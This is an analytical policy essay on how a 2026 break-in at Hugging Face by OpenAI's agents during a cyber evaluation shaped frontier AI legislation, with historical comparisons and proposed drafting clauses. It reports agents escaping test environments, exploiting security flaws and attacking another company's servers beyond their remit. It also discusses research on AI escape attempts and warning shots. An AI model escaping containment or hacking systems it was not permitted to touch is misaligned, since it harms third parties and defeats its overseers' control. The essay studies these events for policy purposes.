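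Opinion polls after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, fit the pattern. In October 2017, Gallup found that 60% of Americans wanted stricter gun laws. The figure rose to 67% in March 2018, a few weeks after the shooting, and fell to 61% by October. Most of the increase disappeared within eight months of the shooting, about as long as Congress took to pass the 1938 drug law and Sarbanes-Oxley.

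Even in the Enron case, attention had begun to fade by the time the House passed the Oxley bill, less than five months after the bankruptcy. The Washington Post remarked at the time on "how easily the momentum for reform can be dissipated" (quoted by the SEC Historical Society). The WorldCom scandal, which reformers could not have planned on, renewed the pressure two months later.

Public interest can also fade before companies have to comply. The 2020 aviation law gave manufacturers two years before new airliners would need a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the 737 MAX by the deadline in December 2022. Congress exempted both on the condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

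## AI incidents and legislation in 2026

In 2026, legislators worked on frontier AI rules both before and after the break-in at Hugging Face, the year's best-known AI incident. Some measures came too early for the break-in to have caused them, so the sequence is a partial test of the theory of policy windows.

### The order of events

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on Thursday 16 July. OpenAI announced on Tuesday 21 July that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then referred to "last week's cyberattack" in a statement reproduced in ABC13 Houston's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). The attack therefore probably took place in the days just before 16 July, though Delangue may have meant the disclosure.

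OpenAI published a fuller and more damaging account on 26 August. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments, and had failed to act on them. In July, legislators knew that the agents that broke out were OpenAI's, but not that the company had had warnings.

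| Date in 2026 | Event | Could the break-in have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability | No |
| May | Illinois legislature passes SB 315 | No |
| First week of June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary testing; House members release a draft AI law (4 June) | No |
| 6 July | Governor Pritzker signs SB 315 | No |
| 16 and 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, disclose the break-in | |
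| 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | It may have affected the timing |
| 9 September | Governor Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 | It may have helped, but both bills dated from 2025 |
| 15 September | OpenAI endorses parts of the FRONTIER Act | Partly |
| 18 September | Newsom orders a review of California's AI safety laws | Yes, together with other incidents |
| 3 November | Midterm elections | Probably not much |
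| 18 November | Newsom's administration publishes *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Yes, for some recommendations |
| 7 December | California legislators introduce AB 1 and SB 27 | Yes for much of AB 1; less clearly for SB 27 |

### Laws that were already on the way

Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require yearly safety audits of frontier developers. Legislators passed it in May, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026), and Pritzker signed it ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the attack did not prompt the law. Legislators had modelled it on the California and New York laws. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Pritzker complained at the signing that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass something similar. The example of other states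 and impatience with Congress seem enough to explain the law.

The Illinois vote may in turn have hurried Congress. Zweifel-Keegan thought the federal draft's appearance so soon afterwards was probably no coincidence, and the draft expanded on the Illinois audit requirement. But policy specialists had been expecting the draft for many weeks, so Illinois can't have been the main reason. The White House was also changing its position. In March it had told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, but by early June Trump had signed the testing order.

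The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI announced the break-in, but its main safety provisions predate the announcement. The U.S. House of Representatives sponsor list shows that the same six House members had released the June draft, which already contained licensed verification bodies, incident reports and daily fines. The break-in may have persuaded them to introduce the safety provisions when they did, separately from the wider draft, but the dates alone can't show that.

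California's auditor laws go back even further. One version of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits from January 2026 and given the Attorney General the unredacted report on request, according to the legislative database Legiplex. SB 813 and AB 1405 had been before the legislature since 2025. By the time Newsom signed them, incidents involving rogue agents had raised doubts about whether companies could evaluate their own systems (MLex, 2026), which probably made the bills easier to support. Yet eight weeks after the disclosure, with the incident still in the news, California had enacted only a framework for voluntary checks.

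### What the break-in changed

Newsom's change of position is the best evidence that the incidents affected policy. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the September order as a response to alarm over rogue AI and a revival of parts of the bill he vetoed two years earlier. The order brought forward the deadline for setting up California's system of verification bodies by eight months, to 1 May 2027. Besides the kill switch and the wider definition of a reportable incident, Newsom asked for advice on placing those bodies inside the large developers and having them verify safety frameworks.

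In the order, though, California Governor Newsom gave several reasons. He cited the hacking by OpenAI's agents, apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and company leaders' own calls for a slower pace and stricter rules. He also blamed "a failure of leadership by the President and Congressional leaders". Newsom had said he would consider running for president in 2028, so he had political reasons to contrast California with Washington regardless of the hacking.

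The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, went further than its brief. Its four outside advisers included Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on new forms of AI regulation. The Governor of California summarised the main recommendations:

- The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards.
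- Developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

Newsom's September list did not include a cap on recursive self-improvement, although it allowed other ideas. The break-in is not an obvious reason to add one, since the agents were attacking another company's servers rather than designing a new model.

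Parts of AB 1 closely fit the break-in. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan justifies the bill partly by citing doubt over whether OpenAI had to report the attack, and the duty to assess models before internal use is also relevant to it. The ideas of embedded evaluators and shutdown orders date back to SB 1047, so the incident more likely revived them than produced them.

The five-month gap between the July break-in and AB 1 makes California's legislature look slower to respond than it was, because it was out of session for much of that time. The 2025–26 session ended on 31 August, five days after OpenAI published its fuller account, and the next began on 7 December.

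Powerful officials support a legislative response. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author of AB 1, according to Mowshowitz. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, Newsroom America reports in *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Before the break-in was disclosed, his campaign's policy page, *Artificial Intelligence*, promised "firm guardrails" against harms that could arise when AI "operates beyond human oversight".

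The clearest effect in Congress was a Republican-led Senate inquiry into OpenAI under Josh Hawley, which Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 10 September. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley called the company's leadership decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings about AI's existential risk. The incident gave Hawley new grounds for criticism, but he was already a critic, having proposed licensing AI developers in 2023.

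### Other causes

The jump in capabilities that Mythos Preview showed in April is the most serious rival explanation for the legislation, and concern about such models led to Trump's June order. The jump is also hard to separate from the break-in, because the same growth in ability enabled agents to attack Hugging Face. Even if the test environment had contained the agents, legislators would have had new reasons to regulate.

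The speed of AI research may matter more for SB 27 than any incident. Mowshowitz writes that a year earlier the bill would have been "well outside the Overton window", the range of ideas that mainstream politics takes seriously. He would not have endorsed it then, and says he does now mainly because recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Newsweek reports that Thomas Woodside, co-founder of one of the bill's sponsors, told his followers that recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. Both men were already worried about AI, so their reasons may not move an ordinary legislator.

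Companies had also begun to accept outside checks before July. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315, and later SB 813 and AB 1405. Only OpenAI's support for a federal mandate, which CBS News reported in September, was new. By then the company faced a Senate inquiry and public anger over the break-in, which gave it a reason to look cooperative. It also had a commercial reason to support the mandate, because the FRONTIER Act would displace many state rules on the same subjects. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that OpenAI preferred federal assessments but that California could help set the rules "in the absence of federal action". The break-in may have affected the timing of OpenAI's endorsement more than its policy goals.

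Jobs and data centres made AI politically important for reasons unrelated to runaway agents. In May, Newsom issued an order on AI and employment and used the announcement to defend California's earlier AI laws (Governor of California, 2026). In the summer, the legislature passed SB 947, which would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026).

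These issues help explain why legislators wanted to be seen acting on AI. They explain less about the details of AB 1, because anger about electricity bills gives people no particular reason to want evaluators inside OpenAI.

### Public opinion and the elections

Most Americans wanted AI rules well before the break-in. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more concerned that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey in April and May 2025, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The two results do not show a trend because the questions differ, and neither pollster asked people to weigh safety against falling behind China.

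Pew has also asked repeatedly whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were "more concerned than excited" rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT was released and people began using the technology, and was 50% in June 2025. Congress passed no frontier safety law during those two years of steady concern, so public support alone was evidently not enough to produce one. An incident could still matter by making people care more about an opinion they already held, but these questions don't measure how strongly people care.

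Evidence from after July is weaker. A lawyer quoted by Newsweek thought public trust in AI had fallen "perhaps to an all-time low" and mentioned the Hugging Face incident, but this is only an impression. In October, California published the results of an online consultation open to every resident. Participants most strongly supported holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). The participants volunteered, so they aren't a representative sample, and because the consultation opened in May, its results can't be used to isolate the effect of the break-in.

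Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) finds little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. By that account, the break-in contributed little to the change of control, which was a separate political event of the kind Kingdon thought could open a policy window.

Campaign money went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. According to Transformer, the industry's groups did poorly in November and the pro-safety groups did well. Legislators may therefore fear industry spending less than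 they did in the spring, which would be another reason December's bills were ambitious. But the results don't show that the money changed any votes, because a group can also do well by backing candidates who were already likely to win.

### Why no federal law followed

By early December, Congress had passed no frontier AI safety statute. The problem was widely recognised and a detailed bipartisan bill existed, so under Kingdon's theory, politics would be the place to look for an explanation.

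Trump's statements about AI risk and regulation were inconsistent. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to AP's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). About two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He might have signed a bill, but its supporters could hardly count on that, and they did not have the votes to override a veto.

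Trade groups also opposed new state requirements. BSA, which represents software companies, argued that California was creating an auditing system before the necessary standards existed, and that it should build on national and international work (quoted by MLex). The objection to the timing is fair, since nobody has settled how to audit a frontier developer. But companies in the industry help write the standards, and they can make this argument for as long as the standards are unfinished.

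The White House responded in September with the voluntary accord that six companies signed. California's leaders proposed binding rules in response to many of the same incidents. Poliquin and his co-authors found a similar pattern after mass shootings, when the two parties drew different lessons. The division over AI is not simply between parties, as Hawley's inquiry shows, and the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both. But its sponsors do not make up a majority, and the Republican leaders who controlled the House calendar had not brought the bill to a vote.

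### What the literature on warning shots predicted

AI safety researchers use "warning shot" for a failure that is alarming enough to get attention but small enough to leave time to act. OpenAI used the term for the break-in. Researchers disagreed for years about how much such an event would help.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith expected that weaker systems might fail visibly before stronger ones could fail catastrophically, and that these failures would bring more attention and money to the problem. He also warned that recognising a problem is different from solving it, because a developer might train away the alarming behaviour without removing its cause and then trust the model more than before.

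Nate Soares was more pessimistic about governments. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), he noted that the Covid-19 pandemic killed millions of people, yet governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He saw little reason to expect a good response to a smaller AI disaster if one that large had not produced such a fairly simple rule. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because the origin of Covid-19 remains disputed, whereas OpenAI acknowledged within days that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so nobody had to argue about whom to regulate. According to Mowshowitz, Soares was still "heartened" by AB 1 and SB 27.

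In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris suggested that a company might keep using a model it had caught trying to escape, because some staff would put the behaviour down to a quirk of training and rivals would continue regardless. Before the break-in, OpenAI behaved much as he suggested, failing to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their tests. But afterwards it paused some training and delayed its largest run, perhaps because the agents had by then harmed another company and the public knew about it.

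So far, the events of 2026 support a position between Carlsmith's hopes and Soares's doubts. Within two months, the break-in changed what California's leaders were willing to propose, although it killed nobody and cost far less than any of the historical disasters. It has not led to a federal law, and the strongest state proposals are still bills.

A warning shot can also focus policymakers too narrowly on the most recent failure. Newsom asked for a wider definition of reportable incidents to cover the ones that had just happened, and Bauer-Kahan's office describes AB 1's change to the definition in the same terms. Her summary mentions no matching change to SB 53's narrow clause on stolen model weights, and no such theft was in the news that summer.

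## Drafting rules before an incident and revising them afterwards

Legislators who write a safety law before an incident must guess what will go wrong, and a bad guess may make a poor practice compulsory. If they wait until after an incident, they know what went wrong but may write a law that addresses only that event.

### Too early or too late

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (Bommasani et al.) calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international review of AI safety. Newsom expressed both sides of it in his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he rejected a solution not based on empirical study of where AI was heading.

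The California report leans towards acting early, citing the history of internet security. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Academics had been calling for better security since the 1970s, but policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time until the weaknesses were too deeply embedded to remove. This is a good argument for early safety work, but it can be used both for and against early law, because if early choices last, mistakes in early laws will last too.

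In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues value SB 53 as a source of evidence for the later laws they say should follow it. But the law can only serve that purpose if it gets the state the right evidence, and SB 53 apparently did not entitle California to a report on the Hugging Face attack.

### Romano's case against crisis laws

The best-known argument against legislating in a crisis is *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), by the Yale law professor Roberta Romano. Congress passed the Act soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Romano reviewed the research on four of its rules: independent audit committees, limits on the consulting that auditors may sell to clients, a ban on company loans to executives, and a requirement that executives personally certify the accounts. The studies gave little reason to expect these rules to work. Most studies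 of the consulting limits, for example, found that auditors who also sold consulting did not do worse audits.

Romano argued that reformers had promoted these ideas for years. With share prices falling and an election approaching, Congress adopted them with little debate about whether they fitted the problem. She wanted the rules made optional.

Robert Prentice and David Spence replied in 2007 that Romano had undervalued the evidence for the rules, and that experts had debated the reforms long before Enron. In 2012 John Coffee of Columbia Law School argued that investors usually win reforms only when a scandal angers the public, because they are scattered and poorly organised while companies lobby all the time. If Congress waited for a calmer moment, he argued, it would probably pass nothing. This explains why reformers act in a crisis, but their proposals may still not work.

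Later research on the Act is mixed. Its most expensive rule was Section 404, on internal financial controls, which was not one of Romano's four. The Securities and Exchange Commission had predicted that it would cost companies an average of about $91,000 a year, not counting auditors' fees. In a 2005 survey of 217 mostly large companies, the first year cost an average of $4.4 million, fees included. Peter Iliev (2010) compared small companies on either side of the rule's size threshold. The companies covered by the rule reported their earnings more cautiously, but they paid much more for audits and lost market value.

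John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2014. They found that its costs had fallen over time and that financial reporting seemed to have improved. They could not say whether the Act's benefits exceeded its costs, because it covered almost every public company at once and left few for comparison.

Costs fell partly because regulators could correct the rule without a new law. Section 404 is a few sentences long, and much of the expense came from the auditing standard that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board wrote to apply it. In 2007 the board replaced that standard with one that let auditors focus on the riskiest controls.

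Romano's criticism partly applies to AB 1. Embedded evaluators and shutdown orders were also ready-made proposals, and nobody has tested either for long at a frontier developer. The Gujarat experiment supports having the state assign auditors, but it took place in factories. Anthropic's voluntary work with embedded evaluators could provide more direct evidence if the company publishes the results before legislators vote.

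### Model bills

A group that drafts a bill before an incident has time to consult engineers, check definitions and find loopholes. Legislators can then introduce the bill within days of the incident. They can also copy another state's law, as New York and Illinois did with California's SB 53.

Copying also spreads mistakes. New York and Illinois copied California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so all three laws have the same gap. A model bill also leaves Romano's objection unresolved, because even a well-drafted proposal may have no evidence behind it. Its drafters could help by publishing the evidence for each clause alongside the text and marking the clauses that have none.

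### Duties triggered by a measured capability

A capability trigger lets legislators agree on a rule without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. The rule applies only once a model can perform a specified task, such as carrying out an expert-level cyberattack unaided.

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes adding such a trigger to the FRONTIER Act. A model would count as a frontier model if it exceeded the computing threshold or scored high enough on any one of a set of benchmarks that the Commerce Department chose and updated. A developer could not escape the law by getting a low score on a model above the computing threshold, but would still have reason to avoid testing a model below it, or to test it badly.

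A capability trigger also makes it harder for developers to plan. Under a July 2025 draft of SB 53, the Attorney General could have changed the definition of "large developer", but only after considering whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could verify the result. A computing threshold does fairly well on all three, but a benchmark does badly on the first because a model can't be scored before it is trained.

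### Delayed start dates

Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026, but developers do not have to hire an auditor until January 2028. The delay of almost 18 months gives auditors time to recruit staff and agree on methods. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have delayed its audits until 2030 for the same reason. There might have been more auditors by then, but the models might also have been very different.

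The SAFE AI Act, a federal discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, shows the same tension. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would start after 18 months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this delay the draft's biggest problem, and reports that the power to halt a dangerous model would apply almost immediately. It is sensible to start that power before the other measures. A duty to report incidents or keep test logs could also start at once, because it doesn't need a new profession of evaluators.

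Start dates can also conflict. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment, whether or not the department had finished. If the department were three months late, developers would have about three months to comply instead of six. If it were seven months late, they would have to publish before they knew the requirements. Starting the developers' deadline when the final rules came out would fix this, but it would also let a slow agency postpone the duty indefinitely.

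### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. In a 2014 article, Romano recommended sunset clauses for financial laws passed in a crisis, because they force legislators to review those laws once they know more.

Two American examples show how expiry dates can fail. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent. The 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lasted ten years, and in 2004 Congress let it lapse without a decisive vote on what it had achieved. Renewal can become a formality, or a determined minority can end a law by blocking a vote.

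If legislators do nothing, developers gain when a safety duty expires, and states gain when a limit on their power expires. The Great American AI Act draft contains a limit of this kind, displacing state laws on model development for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Another option is to leave stricter state laws in place. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan took this approach in November 2026 in a revised FRONTIER Act, which sets a federal minimum. Jay Obernolte, who led the July version, has not formally joined the new one.

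### Compulsory reviews

Section 22757.14 of SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to assess the law each year and recommend updates, taking into account international and federal standards and the views of interested parties, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), they concern the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

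The definition of "critical safety incident", which caused trouble in 2026, is not among them, so Newsom had to order a separate review of it. Legislators had expected the technology to outgrow the thresholds, but the reporting rule failed first. A better clause would require a review of the whole law every year and within, say, 60 days of any serious incident, whether or not the law had required a report.

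A review also changes nothing until legislators act on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, criticises SB 53 for this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, though it mainly objects to copying SB 53 into federal law. ARI thinks California can probably amend its own law when needed, because its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, while Congress can take years to act even when most members agree. ARI wants a federal agency to be able to change which developers the law covers, what their frameworks must contain and which incidents they must report.

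California's record is less reassuring than ARI suggests. Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July 2026, and AB 1 followed in December. An ordinary bill that passes in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the attack. An urgency statute can take effect sooner, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. SB 27 would have to pass as an urgency statute to meet its start date of 1 April 2027.

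### Standards set by an agency

Legislators can avoid much of this delay by putting the goal in the statute and letting an agency write the details. The July FRONTIER Act would do this for safety frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have to review its requirements at least once a year. King considers the lack of fixed technical standards one of the bill's main strengths.

The bill would meet only part of ARI's demand. The department could change what frameworks must contain, but it could only raise the coverage thresholds, and it could not change the definition of an incident by rule. If a new kind of incident fell outside that definition, Congress would have to amend the law.

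Agencies can be slow too. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office found that federal workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average to develop and issue. Deadlines help, but an agency without enough experts may meet them by copying what companies already do. The Institute for Progress recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, partly so that the government can understand automated AI research.

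An agency is better placed to decide how to test a model than to decide how much risk the public should accept. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could, in practice, ban fully automated AI research. The agency would then be making one of the most important political decisions in the field, and a new administration could reverse it.

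### A trigger clause for automated AI research

AB 1 and the revised FRONTIER Act both treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, so someone must define the term. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* opposes setting standards for self-improving systems for now, because it doubts that policymakers could design those standards. The worry about waiting is that recursive self-improvement could begin as early as the summer of 2027.

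The Governor of California describes it as a model designing its own successor "without human input". Developers could easily avoid this legal test, since having one engineer approve each training run would be human input. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline would count, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results.

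A clause could avoid both problems by measuring how much AI speeds up research instead of whether people are involved. In outline, it might read:

1. **Trigger.** The duties apply once AI agents have at least doubled the speed of a large frontier developer's AI research over any three months, compared with the same staff and computing without agents.
2. **Measurement.** The developer measures this every three months by a method that the state publishes, and embedded evaluators check the result.
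3. **Missing results.** If the developer does not measure the speed-up properly, the law presumes that the trigger has been met.
4. **Duties.** The developer tells the state within seven days. It may not use a new model for AI research until evaluators have tested it and named staff have approved its use.
5. **Updates.** The state may change the method at any time, but only legislators may change the factor of two.

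Under this clause, both of Lorica's agents count to the extent that they speed up the work. The presumption in the third part removes the incentive not to check, but the measurement would still be open to dispute.

Suppose a typical project used to take 100 hours: 60 writing code, 25 waiting for experiments to run and 15 deciding what to try. Agents now write the code ten times faster, so that part takes six hours and the whole project takes 46. The speed-up is 100 ÷ 46, or about 2.2, which meets the trigger.

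The developer replies that its agents start so many experiments that each project now waits 35 hours for computing instead of 25. Each project therefore takes 56 hours, so the speed-up is about 1.8 and the clause does not apply. The state might answer that what matters is that the company finishes more projects each month. Both sides have a reasonable case, so the published method would have to specify whether to count hours per project or projects per month.

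Comparing this with work done without agents is also difficult. The most reliable method would be to randomly assign research tasks to be done with or without agents. But engineers who have relied on agents for a year may have become slower without them, which would exaggerate the speed-up, and a company will not want to slow down half its important work for a test.

Asking staff how much AI helps them is cheaper. According to Lifland and colleagues, SB 27 would require the largest developers to publish reports that include employee surveys on this question. In a 2025 METR experiment, however, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without, and believed the tools had made them 20% faster when they had actually taken 19% longer with them. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but employees may still misjudge how much the tools help.

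The state could instead measure the share of computing that goes to AI research, as SB 27's cap would. Lifland and colleagues warn that developers could keep this figure low by choosing which chips to assign to research, even though the measure looks more objective. Suppose a company uses 50 chips for research and 50 for customers, and the customers' chips perform three times as many operations per hour. Research takes up half the chips but only a quarter of the operations. Counting chip-hours would prevent this, but the company could then understate its research by giving it the fastest chips.
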